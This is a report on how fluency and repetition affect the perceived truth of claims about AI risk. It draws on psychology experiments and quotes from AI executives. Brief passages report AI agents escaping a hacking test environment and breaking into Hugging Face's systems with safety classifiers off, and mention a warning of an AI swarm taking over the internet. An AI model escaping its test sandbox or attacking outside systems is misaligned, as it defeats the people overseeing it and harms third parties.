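# Rhetorical Fluency and the Formation of Public Beliefs about AI Risk

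## How a claim about AI can seem true

Processing fluency is how easy a statement feels to read, understand or recall. Psychologists study it because it affects judgments that ought to rest on other things, including whether a statement is true. Claims about the dangers of artificial intelligence are a natural place to look for this effect because few people can test them for themselves, specialists disagree about them, and many concern events that have not happened.

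Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in an October 2026 interview that AI is "completely in our control" (Nolan, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*, 2026). A month earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that in six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers controlled by one attacker (quoted in Franzen, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, 2026).

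Checking Huang's statement would take inside knowledge of how well companies contain their systems, including unreleased ones. Checking Amodei's would take a forecast of what future systems will be able to do, and at what cost. Most voters and legislators can do neither. They can still consider who is speaking and what that person stands to gain, or look to a party or a trusted friend. They may also go by how easy the statement is to understand. Huang compared AI agents to web browsers, which once let a bad site infect a computer until engineers isolated each site from the rest of the machine, and he said agents need the same treatment. Anyone who has used a browser can follow that. Amodei's picture of one swarm holding the whole internet is also easy to understand. But a listener can't tell from this ease whether the containment holds or the swarm is feasible.

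### The terms

Perceived truth is how true a person thinks a statement is, whether or not it is true. Experimenters measure it by asking people to choose between "true" and "false", or to rate the statement on a scale, such as from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate".

*Fluency, prediction and motivation* distinguishes perceptual fluency, the ease of recognising something, from conceptual fluency, the ease of working out what it means. Small grey type reduces perceptual fluency, while machine-learning jargon reduces conceptual fluency even in large black type. *The convergence paradox* lists truth, familiarity and safety among the qualities people infer from either kind of ease.

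An influential model by the psychologists Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer holds that fluency feels much the same whatever produces it, so a finding about typefaces should carry over to wording or memory. *Conceptual fluency in inductive reasoning* treats that generality as an assumption that needs testing. This doubt matters here because much of the evidence on fluency comes from materials that look nothing like a speech about AI.

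An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of systems already in use, applied a stricter definition, which required a system to be able to pursue a broad objective, such as "make money", by breaking it into subgoals, and to change its surroundings through software tools instead of only conversing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most agents are not fully autonomous, and *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) calls for a new definition because the word is used so loosely. When two people hear a claim about "agents", one may think of a shopping assistant and the other of the OpenAI agents that escaped a hacking test in the summer of 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They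 will then disagree about the claim because they have understood it differently.

In this report, a dismissive claim is one that dangers from AI agents are unreal, remote or trivial, and an alarmist claim is one that they are grave or near. Either kind of claim can be right. The two words describe only a claim's direction here, though in ordinary speech they imply that it is wrong.

Amodei's sentence shows why the label cannot replace an argument. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, asked computer security professionals about it. Rahul Madduluri of the firm Doppel said that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considered a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible, because the internet runs on so many different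 networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training body, pointed to running costs. An ordinary botnet runs on the machines it hijacks, whereas an AI swarm needs models and computing power that somebody must supply. A person could accept both Madduluri's claim about the damage and Dhamani's objection to the words "entire internet".

Dismissive claims can come with arguments as well. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) argues that a general intelligence would stop and question a plan once events showed it to be absurd. On this view, systems that keep going, as the Hugging Face agents did, have reached the limits of their generality rather than rebelled. The essay grants, as it must, that AI still poses risks, because a system that cannot question its plan can do a good deal of harm while carrying it out.

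### Five things that pass for one belief

Saying that someone "believes in AI risk" may mean that the person rates a statement about the danger as true, assigns the danger a probability, worries about it, ranks it high among public problems, or supports a policy against it. These often occur together, but any one can change without the others.

A reader who had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in may doubt the sentence "AI agents have escaped a test environment", and will rate it true after reading about the incident. If the same reader then finds Archer and Suhendra convincing, they will not count the incident as evidence of rogue AI. They will therefore have changed their rating of the sentence without changing their probability of an AI takeover or whatever depends on it.

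People can change how likely they think a claim is without changing whether they rate it true or false. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang has put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Someone who moved from zero to 10 per cent would have changed their mind a great deal, but would still rate the sentence "AI will wipe out humanity within ten years" false, because the event remains unlikely. They may also feel no more anxious than before and want no new law.

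People can become more worried about AI without learning much that is new. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, recounts how the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told a BBC television interviewer in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the interviewer answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball finds the reaction odd because the philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out the warnings in a 2014 book, and Hinton had been giving his own since he left Google in 2023. A viewer who already accepted a figure like Hubinger's would have learned little from the exchange but might still have been more worried after it. Ball objects to the framing, in which the people who build AI also decide what everyone else should fear, and not to the worry or the number.

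How high AI ranks among people's concerns depends on what else concerns them, so its rank can change even when nothing about AI has changed. A voter who loses a job may move AI from third place to eighth without changing their opinion of it. The same can happen when people rank the dangers of AI against each other. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more troubled by people using AI to oppress and kill other people than by extinction. New evidence of such misuse would make extinction a lower priority by comparison without making it less likely.

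Support for a policy depends on the policy's drawbacks and whether it would work. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told reporters in September 2026 that a takeover by machines was "just not gonna happen". IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports that in the same remarks he called hacking the most obvious danger of the leading models and argued against "a massive new regulatory regime". He wanted to try competition and existing product-liability law first, and to add rules only if those failed. Vance's support for regulation could therefore rise after a few disappointing court cases, even if his view of the danger did not change.

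Similarly, a person who expects more harm from AI may also be more willing to accept it. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, foresees a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from his rivals' open-source models and has said that the world may have to accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits. Huang expects less harm but is stricter about it. He thinks that better containment would have prevented every incident so far, and told Nolan that society should accept none.

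Experiments on fluency and truth measure how true people rate a claim to be. If easier wording raises that rating, separate evidence is still needed for each further effect, such as whether people think the risk is more probable, worry about it more, give it higher priority or support different policies.

### Scepticism and accuracy

Even a reader's truth ratings can mislead. Suppose a reader judges ten claims about AI agents, five true and five false, and calls seven of them true. After a friend warns that people exaggerate about AI, the reader tries again and calls only three true.

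| The reader's state | True claims called true (of 5) | False claims called true (of 5) | "True" answers in all | Correct answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Warned in general terms | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Better informed | 4 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

The warned reader accepts two fewer false claims and two fewer true ones, so the score stays at six. The warning changed response bias, a general lean towards answering "true" or "false" whatever the statement. It did not improve discernment, which is how well a person's ratings separate true statements from false ones. The simplest measure of discernment is the share of true claims called true minus the share of false claims called true. This is 0.2 for both the trusting reader and the warned reader, and 0.6 for the better informed one.

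Signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of judgments like these, leads to the same conclusion. Let *H* be the share of true claims called true, *F* the share of false claims called true, and *z* the function that turns a share into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity is then *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and the lean towards "false" is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. Trusting and warned readers both have a sensitivity of 0.59, but the lean is −0.55 for trusting readers and +0.55 for warned readers. The better informed reader has a sensitivity of 1.68 and a lean of zero.

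Researchers report a standardised effect size, *d* or *g*, to compare experiments that use different scales. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. A *d* of 0.5 means that the average person in one group scores half a standard deviation above the average of the other. If the scores follow a bell curve, that person scores higher than about 69 per cent of the other group.

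Real readers can also become more sceptical with little change in how accurately they judge news. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated true news and news that fact-checkers had found false. People told the two apart well (*d* = 1.12) and leaned slightly towards disbelief (*d* = 0.32). Some of the experiments compared news that favoured a reader's own political side with news that favoured the other. Readers were much more sceptical of news favouring the other side, a difference of 0.78, but their ability to tell true from false differed by only 0.08, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Political disagreement thus had much the same effect as the friend's warning.

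Whether people lean toward believing or doubting a claim depends on the setting. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, review experiments in which people tend to accept what they read, the reverse of what Pfänder and Altay found for news. They also cite work in which that tendency disappeared when people could answer "unsure". These findings give little basis for assuming that the public starts out either gullible or cynical about AI.

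If easy wording raises readers' ratings of true and false claims by the same amount, it makes readers more inclined to believe claims in general but doesn't change how well they tell true ones from false ones. They get worse at telling them apart when the false claims are easier to read. So which claims in a debate are easy to read matters as much as how much easy wording raises the rating of any one claim.

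Discernment can be measured only against known answers, which many disputed claims about AI lack. Amodei's window of six to twelve months runs from March to September 2027, and he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, so the absence of a takeover in that period would not prove him wrong. Claims about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, are even harder to check. The fair test of a belief about such risks is whether it follows the evidence available now.

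### The argument in four premises

The case that fluency distorts beliefs about AI danger runs as follows:

1. Fluency raises perceived truth.
2. It does so for contested and important claims, as well as for trivia.
3. The effect is large enough to matter.
4. In the AI debate, fluency is a poor guide to truth.

If all four hold, some of what the public and lawmakers believe about AI agents comes from how speakers have phrased their claims, which could mislead them into complacency or panic. The case is much weaker if any one of the four fails.

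Laboratory work on print, wording and repetition supports the claim that statements seem truer when they are easier to process. It includes studies of the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. Much of this work used statements that nobody has a stake in. People who encounter a claim about AI may already follow a party line, work in the industry or hold a settled view, and any of these could outweigh the effect of fluency, as strong prior knowledge might.

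Whether an effect is large enough to matter depends on what it has to change. If the public were evenly split over a claim and their ratings followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 would turn the split into roughly 58 to 42, enough to decide a referendum. The same shift is about a quarter of the effect that political disagreement had on scepticism about news. To affect a law, it would also have to outlast the experiment and change more than people's ratings.

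People learn to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. Antes and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Christian Unkelbach in which participants were trained on statements where the hard-to-read ones tended to be true. Afterwards, they leaned towards believing statements that were hard to read. Trusting ease is sensible where true statements are usually the easier ones, but there are reasons to doubt that this holds for AI. Accurate accounts carry awkward qualifications. For instance, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test of hacking ability, with their safety classifiers switched off. Speakers on every side have reason to leave out such details. However, people who understand a subject well can often explain it plainly, and a claim is sometimes hard to follow because the person making it is confused.

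## Ease of reading as a cue to truth and to safety

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied the colour of the type to test whether ease of reading alone makes a statement seem truer. Rewriting a sentence to make it easier usually changes its meaning a little, so a researcher can't be sure that ease made the difference. Changing the colour avoids this problem because the words stay the same.

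Reber and Schwarz had 229 undergraduates read 32 statements on a computer screen, each placing a city in a country, such as "Osorno is in Chile". Half of the statements used well-known cities and the rest used obscure ones, and some were false. Some statements appeared in red or blue, which stand out on a white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to see. The students judged the fainter statements true at about the rate expected from guessing, and the clearer ones significantly more often. According to Antes and colleagues, this happened whether or not a statement was true. The clearer colors thus seem to have changed response bias, the students' overall tendency to answer "true", without changing discernment, their ability to tell true statements from false ones.

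*The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) gives the effect as small, at *d* = 0.13, about a quarter of the average effect of repeating a statement. An effect of that size would turn an even split among readers into about 55 to 45.

Other experiments on readable type have found effects ranging from unclear to very large. Silva and colleagues cite one by Parks and Toth in which readability had no significant effect of its own, and one by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke with a *d* of 0.51. They also cite values between 1.09 and 1.65 from Unkelbach's training experiment, but the training could explain why those values are so large.

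Hansen and colleagues thought that a sudden change in ease matters most. Schwarz et al. (2021), a review of several decades of fluency research, explains that people notice changes in ease more than a constant level of it. If so, a plain sentence would gain more credibility in a hearing full of jargon than in a speech that was plain throughout. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tested the idea in two online studies. People read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer, even when a clear statement followed a run of faint ones. After pooling their results with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought. People may have read the high-contrast statements faster without feeling that they were easier to read, and the feeling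 is what should matter, but the same colours had been enough to produce the effect in the earlier experiments.

### How ease could pass for truth

The usual explanation is misattribution. People notice that a statement is easy to read but not why, and they attribute the ease to the statement itself.

Easy reading is mildly pleasant, and electrodes on the face pick up extra activity in the muscle used for smiling. But people can't tell from the feeling alone what caused it. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, points out that a text may be hard to follow because the reader is tired, the light is poor or the argument makes no sense. People readily notice the difficulty but are bad at telling which of these caused it. In an experiment by Schwarz and Hyunjin Song, people who read exercise instructions in a hard-to-read typeface expected the exercise itself to be harder.

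People interpret the feeling of ease according to the question they are answering. When asked whether they have seen a word before, they tend to think they have if it is easy to see. When asked how long a word stayed on the screen, they tend to overestimate the time if they have seen it before. Reber and Schwarz suggested that when people judge whether a statement is true, ease makes it feel familiar, and they assume that a familiar statement is probably true. Schwarz et al. describe other ways that ease can affect judgments of truth. People judge a claim by whether it fits what they know, is internally consistent, comes from a credible source, is accepted by others and is supported by evidence. Claims that meet these standards are usually easier to process, so ease is a reasonable shortcut unless something irrelevant, such as the colour of the type, produces it.

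If this account is right, the effect should disappear once people spot the real cause. Schwarz et al. cite an experiment by Novemsky and colleagues in which the difficulty of reading a text stopped influencing readers' choices once they realised that the typeface caused it. But people can miss even an obvious cause. Newman and Schwarz varied the sound quality of scientists' conference talks and radio interviews, and listeners found the same scientists less compelling, and their research less important, when the recording was poor.

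People would presumably find it even harder to spot what makes a well-written sentence about AI easy to read. They can blame a faint screen or a bad phone line when words are hard to take in, but the ease of good prose comes from the same words that make the claim.

*Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) instead proposes that people learn from experience to trust statements that are easy to process. The two accounts are compatible, since someone could learn that rule and then misapply it when colour makes a statement easy to read. When Unkelbach trained people to distrust clear type, they also became more suspicious of statements they had seen before. But when Silva and colleagues varied colour and repetition separately within one test, the suspicion of clear type did not spread to repeated statements. People can apparently tell some kinds of ease apart, so a result about type may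 not hold for wording.

### Hard names and danger

Something with a name that is easy to pronounce may also seem less dangerous. Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, asked 20 students to imagine reading food labels and to rate ten invented additives from 1 (very safe) to 7 (very harmful). Every name had twelve letters, but five, such as Magnalroxate, were easy to pronounce, and five, such as Hnegripitrom, were hard. The hard names averaged 4.12 and the easy ones 3.70 (reported *d* = 0.75). A second study, with 15 students, found a wider gap, 4.76 against 3.68. These students also rated the additives with hard names as newer, and this perceived novelty statistically accounted for part of the difference in perceived harm.

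Song and Schwarz tested whether people simply dislike whatever is hard to say by asking 35 students about rides at an imaginary amusement park. Students who wanted to avoid rides that would make them sick rated the hard-named rides as riskier than the easy-named ones (4.35 against 3.02), and those looking for excitement rated them as more adventurous (4.04 against 3.06). Unfamiliarity could explain both results, because it can make a ride seem both more dangerous and more thrilling, whereas dislike should have made the hard-named rides seem duller.

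Bahník and Vranka (2017), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, also found that people judged additives with hard-to-pronounce names more harmful when the study used the original names, but not when it used new ones. In a final study, the effect returned only when the hard names were also longer, so length could have caused it. People still judged the hard new names more novel but not more harmful, which casts doubt on the idea that things seem dangerous because they seem novel.

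The failure shows why stimulus sampling matters, meaning the choice of which items to test. Song and Schwarz's students were a sample of people, and the ten additives were likewise a sample of all the names they could have invented. Testing more students gives a better estimate of how people react to those ten names, but it gives no information about other names. Suppose that names differ in how harmful they sound, for reasons unrelated to pronunciation, with a standard deviation of half a point on the seven-point scale. The gap between the averages of two random sets of five names would then have a standard deviation of

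√(0.5²/5 + 0.5²/5) ≈ 0.32 points.

A gap of 0.42, the size found in the first additive study, would occur by chance in nearly a fifth of such draws, in one direction or the other. A chance gap of this kind would reappear in every later study that used the same ten names. Several later studies of additives and medicines did reuse them, so their agreement with the original is weaker support than it seems. Bahník and Vranka therefore recommend treating the stimulus as a random factor. The analysis then estimates how much ratings vary between names as well as between people, and its conclusion can extend to untested names.

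Schwarz et al. reply that some of the new names were real medicine names with a typing error added, so they may have stayed familiar despite being hard to say. They add that a name's effect depends on the other names in the set, and that readers must at least silently pronounce a word before its difficulty can matter. These are fair objections to particular tests, but they also imply that the effect depends on details that someone naming a product could hardly predict.

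Studies of stock prices cover a much larger set of names. Alter and Oppenheimer found that $1,000 invested in newly listed companies with pronounceable ticker symbols, such as KAR, would have earned $85.35 more on the first day than the same sum in companies with unpronounceable ones, such as RDO. By the end of the first year the advantage had fallen to $20.25, presumably because investors had learned more about the companies. Green and Jame studied 14,926 companies and also found higher valuations for those with short, easy names. But companies choose their names, and those that choose easy ones may differ in other ways, so we can't conclude from these figures that pronunciation changed anyone's sense of risk.

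### Hard type and careful thought

If ease of reading makes people too trusting, difficulty might make them more careful. Alter and colleagues reported that students solved reasoning problems more accurately when the problems appeared in a hard-to-read typeface. They proposed that people take the difficulty as a sign that something may be wrong and stop relying on their first answer.

Thompson and colleagues had trouble replicating the result, according to *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014). Trippas and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had confused better reasoning with a change in how readily people accepted an argument, so they used signal detection measures to separate the two. Their 76 students each judged whether the conclusions of 64 short arguments followed from the premises. Half of the students read the arguments in bold black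 Courier, and the other half in a small, light-grey, italic script.

The script made accuracy worse. Given one valid and one invalid argument, a student would pick out the valid one about 74 per cent of the time in plain type and 64 per cent in the script. Average accuracy was lower with the script both among students who did well on a separate test of reasoning ability and among those who did badly. The script also didn't reduce the students' tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believed. One experiment of this size can't establish that hard-to-read type always does harm, but it doesn't support the hope that a little difficulty makes readers more discerning. Later work that Antes and colleagues cite raises the further doubt that an odd typeface may sometimes improve performance merely because it attracts attention.

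### Two predictions about AI

These experiments used cities, food additives and amusement rides, so any conclusion about AI is an inference. They suggest that a claim about a danger should seem truer when it is easier to read. For example, people should be more likely to believe "An AI agent could copy itself onto another company's computers" than the same claim in the vocabulary of a security report. The experiments also suggest that an AI system should seem safer if its name is familiar and easy to read.

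Both effects would help someone making a dismissive claim. Huang's browser comparison is easy to follow, and it also likens AI agents to something people use every day without fear. For an alarmist claim, the effects would conflict. A warning in plain words about a system with a friendly name might seem true but not very frightening, while unfamiliar technical terms might make the system sound more dangerous but the warning less believable.

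The prediction about truth has better support than the prediction about safety. An experimenter can show the same statement in clear type to one person and in faint type to another, so any difference in their judgments can't come from what the statement says. Names don't allow this control, because changing how hard a name is to pronounce makes it a different name. The prediction about safety also rests on a link that disappeared when Bahník and Vranka changed the names. It may be even less reliable for new technology. Schwarz et al. describe work by Cho in which easy names lost their advantage once people took a hard name as a sign of an advanced product. Some buyers may see an AI system with a hard name the same way.

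The first premise, that fluency raises perceived truth, has better support than the safety prediction, but the support from these manipulations alone is still weak. Clear type has sometimes made people more likely to judge simple factual statements true, but the original effect was small, and the most recent attempts to find one failed. The premise never depended on the colour of the type deciding what a voter thinks about AI agents, but it does need evidence that ease from other sources, such as repetition or wording, has a larger and more reliable effect.

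## Repetition and perceived truth

Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process without changing its wording, and psychologists have studied repetition far more than typography. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had college students judge 60 statements true or false and say how sure they were. The statements covered topics including politics, sport and the arts, and all sounded plausible, but few students would have known whether they were true. They included the true statement "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" and the false claim that the capybara, a rodent, is the largest of the marsupials.

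The students rated statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, mixed in with others that appeared only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the others stayed level. The students had therefore not just become more trusting over the month.

This was the first demonstration of the illusory truth effect. Most later experiments are shorter. People read a list of statements, often rating how interesting each one is, and then judge the truth of statements in a second list that mixes old statements with new ones. Researchers usually rotate the statements, so that each is old for some people and new for others. They measure the effect as the difference between the average truth ratings of old and new statements.

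### How large the effect is

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak or negative results were scarcer than expected, which suggests that some were never published. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated the average effect of repetition at *g* = 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), nearly three times the effect reported for clear type. Many of the original papers left out statistics needed for the calculation, but the average stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 whichever plausible values Ye and colleagues substituted.

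If ratings of new and repeated statements form two bell curves of the same width, an effect of 0.37 means that about 64 per cent of the ratings of repeated statements are above the average rating of new ones. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent. The curves still overlap a great deal, so if we drew one rating of each kind at random, the repeated statement would have the higher rating only about 60 per cent of the time.

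The average hides large differences between studies:

| Kind of study | Average effect (*g*) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia and other standard statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Claims, such as opinions | 0.47 | 12 |
| People only read the statements at first | 0.47 | 73 |
| People judged their truth at first | 0.10 | 78 |
| No cue about truth at first | 0.43 | 287 |
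| A cue that the statement was true | 0.70 | 33 |
| A cue that the statement was false | −0.18 | 40 |
| Test more than a week later | 0.25 | 41 |

The result for headlines matters most here, because people meet many claims about AI as headlines. With an effect of 0.17, only 57 per cent of ratings of repeated headlines would be above the average for new ones. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers chose ambiguous trivia but did not always choose ambiguous headlines, and that people may read social media posts more warily. The larger figure for claims comes from only 12 results, and its confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 0.73. Neither figure is a safe estimate for claims about AI.

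The negative figure means that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones when something had marked them as false. Telling people afterwards that a statement was wrong, or that its source was unreliable, reversed the effect, but simple labels made no reliable difference.

Repetition raised ratings of true and false statements by similar amounts (0.46 and 0.33, a difference that could be due to chance). Like clear type, it therefore mostly affects response bias rather than discernment.

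Together, the features that Ye and colleagues examined accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation between studies. Some of the rest may come from the particular statements researchers chose, the same problem that invalidated the findings on hard names. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026) describes a collection of individual responses from 59 studies and 12,249 participants, which should help researchers test this.

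### Why 64 per cent is not a probability of catastrophe

The 64 per cent is the share of ratings that lie above a certain point. It does not measure how probable any one person thinks an AI catastrophe is, so it does not show that hearing a warning twice moves someone's estimate from 50 per cent to 64 per cent.

The rating scales do not show how much someone's probability estimate changes either. A common one has six points, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Someone who gives human extinction a 2 per cent chance and someone who gives it a 20 per cent chance might both answer "probably false". If repetition moved the first person to "possibly false", we could not tell whether their estimate had doubled or had hardly changed and they just felt less sure of it. Effect sizes are even harder to translate into probabilities, because the same half-point rise gives a larger *g* when people's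 ratings are close together than when they vary widely.

Researchers also choose trivia that people are unlikely to know, so that truth ratings have room to change. Few people have so little idea of what to believe about human extinction.

In *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) asked people to rate their belief in headlines and political statements on a 100-point scale. They report repetition effects of 0.8 to 3.8 points. Even if we read those as percentage points, which the scale doesn't strictly allow, they are small compared with the gap between Huang's zero and Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent.

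### Diminishing returns

Politicians and chief executives repeat their claims far more often than most experiments repeat statements. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, therefore showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked them a week later to rate how true each was on a scale from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.64, statements seen once before averaged 4.26, and those seen 9, 18 and 27 times averaged 4.78, 4.72 and 4.87. The first viewing raised the average rating by 0.62 points, about as much as the next 26 combined (0.61).

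Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the number of viewings adds about the same amount to perceived truth. They found no significant rise after nine viewings. The analysis included only 57 of the 151 people who had agreed to take part, so the curve's exact shape is uncertain. An earlier experiment with 51 people and up to nine viewings produced a similar pattern.

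Completing 440 trials in about an hour is very different from following the news. For *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel sent people five text messages a day for 15 days, each containing a trivia statement to rate for interest. In a final survey, 435 people rated how true the statements were, having by then seen each one between 1 and 16 times. Truth ratings again rose logarithmically with repetition, by a quarter of a point or less on a six-point scale each time the number of exposures doubled. Spacing the messages out rather than sending them on consecutive days made no detectable difference. Participants rated true statements almost a point higher than false ones, and repetition did not change that gap.

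If claims about AI follow the same curve, wide coverage would most increase the perceived truth of claims that most people have never heard. Repetition would already have had most of its effect on someone who has read for years that AI could escape human control.

Repetition can also reduce trust in a speaker. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback, who put the sentence "microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations" into a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme once, three, five or seven times. Their analysis suggested that repetition made the claim more believable but also made readers suspect that the founder was trying to persuade them, which lowered their trust in the founder and offset some of the gain in believability. A chief executive who gives the same assurance seven times in one interview would run the same risk, but might avoid it by spreading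 the assurance over seven interviews.

### Claims that people already reject

Many people dismiss the idea of an AI takeover as absurd, while others can't see how anyone could be calm about one. If repetition makes claims seem truer only when people have no opinion about them, then the fluency argument's second premise, that the effect reaches contested and important claims, is false.

Knowing the facts protects people less than one might expect. Hassan and Barber cite work in which repetition raised ratings of "The fastest land animal is the leopard", even though people knew this was false. The evidence on wildly implausible statements is less consistent. Ye and colleagues note that repetition has not reliably raised ratings of these, but *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, by Fazio, Rand and Pennycook, supports the claim in its title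 with a simulation and a preregistered experiment. The results may differ because the rating scale can miss small changes in belief at its lower end. Someone who is certain that the earth is not a perfect square will answer "definitely false" both times, even if repetition makes them slightly less certain. The same could happen with someone who dismisses human extinction out of hand.

Being wrong about leopards harms nobody, so climate change is a harder test. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, showed people claims typical of either climate scientists or climate sceptics, for eight seconds each. Fifteen minutes later, they rated those claims and some new ones from 1 to 6. The main analyses covered 47 people in the first experiment and 110 in the second, all of whom accepted climate science.

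| Experiment and type of claim | New | Seen once before |
|---|---|---|
| First, scientists' claims | 3.57 | 4.32 |
| First, sceptics' claims | 2.88 | 3.37 |
| Second, scientists' claims | 3.70 | 4.56 |
| Second, sceptics' claims | 3.18 | 3.78 |

People consistently rated claims from their own side as truer, but seeing a claim once before made it seem truer whichever side it came from. In the second experiment, they rated sceptics' claims they had already seen as slightly truer than new claims from scientists. Even among the 36 people a questionnaire classed as "Alarmed" about the climate, the truth rating for sceptics' claims rose from 2.97 for new claims to 3.50 for repeated ones.

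Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference between the gains for the two sides. However, the gain was about a quarter of a point larger for the scientists' claims in both experiments, and the samples were too small to rule out a real difference of that size. The second experiment used only four claims from each side. Each claim was new to some participants and repeated for others, so a few odd claims could not have created the effect, whereas odd names could have done so in the research on food additives. Odd claims could still make the effect look larger or smaller than it is for climate claims in general. The samples also included too few sceptics to show how repeating scientists' claims affects them. Participants saw the opposing claims in a mixed list, without confrontation, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that a more confrontational presentation might provoke more resistance.

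No published experiment seems to have tested whether repeating claims about the dangers of AI makes people think they are truer. The closest papers are *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), which tests language models in a simulated social network, and *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025), which reports an eight-country study of fake videos made with AI. The climate experiments are therefore the best available guide. They suggest that on a second hearing, people who worry about AI will find "just not gonna happen" a little more believable, and people who don't worry will find a warning a little more believable.

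*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* also notes that familiarity can make things seem more likeable or important, but that most illusory truth experiments with people don't test whether repetition has this effect. A repeated warning about AI might therefore move the subject up someone's list of concerns through familiarity alone. Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, mention an effect in the other direction, in which repetition makes an act seem less unethical. A tenth report of an AI agent breaking into a company's systems could thus be easier to believe than the first but less shocking.

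News coverage often repeats both sides. *Repeating aids believing*, Schwarz, Jiang and colleagues' plain account of the climate research, criticises journalists for making untrue claims familiar by giving sceptics equal space. A report that quotes both Huang and Amodei would presumably make each more believable but leave their relative credibility about the same. Jiang and colleagues' advice to repeat true claims and stop repeating false ones is harder to follow when experts still disagree about which claims are true.

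### One speaker or several

Hearing a claim from three people should count for more than hearing it three times from one person. Pillai and Fazio ran three experiments with 718 people to test whether it does (*Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*). They used true news stories that several outlets had covered, such as a hacker's attempt to poison a Florida city's water supply, and participants rated each headline from 1 to 6.

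In the first experiment, people saw some headlines three times in the same words and others three times in different outlets' wording. New headlines averaged 3.64, exact repeats 3.84 and paraphrased ones 3.81. The second experiment kept the wording the same but showed each headline beside a photograph of the person sharing the story. Headlines from one person averaged 3.81, those from three people 3.79 and new ones 3.66. The third experiment compared one person repeating the same words with three people who each used their own, and again there was no significant difference.

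A study can fail to find a difference because it is too small, so Pillai and Fazio also calculated how well each hypothesis fitted the data. The results of the first two experiments were eight to ten times as likely if the two kinds of repetition had equal effects as they were if the effects differed.

Repetition makes a claim seem truer even when the claim is paraphrased, which matters for the debate about AI because people rarely hear a claim twice in identical words. This also suggests that the ease of processing a repeated claim comes mainly from its meaning. According to one theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, so people find the statement more coherent the next time, however it is phrased. Psychologists usually treat this theory as complementary to the fluency account, since a coherent statement is also easier to process.

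Participants may have shown no preference for three speakers over one because they forgot who had said what. When asked how many different people had shared a headline, they answered 1.92 on average when one person had shared it and 2.11 when three had. But the third of participants who remembered best showed no preference either, although even their memories were poor. The speakers were also strangers shown in photographs, and people may well keep better track when the speakers are a party leader, a Nobel laureate and the head of an AI company.

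### A bias or a sensible rule

Orchinik and colleagues think that believing repeated statements is a reasonable policy when most sources are honest. The word "illusory" and the misattribution account of fluency both imply that it is a mistake.

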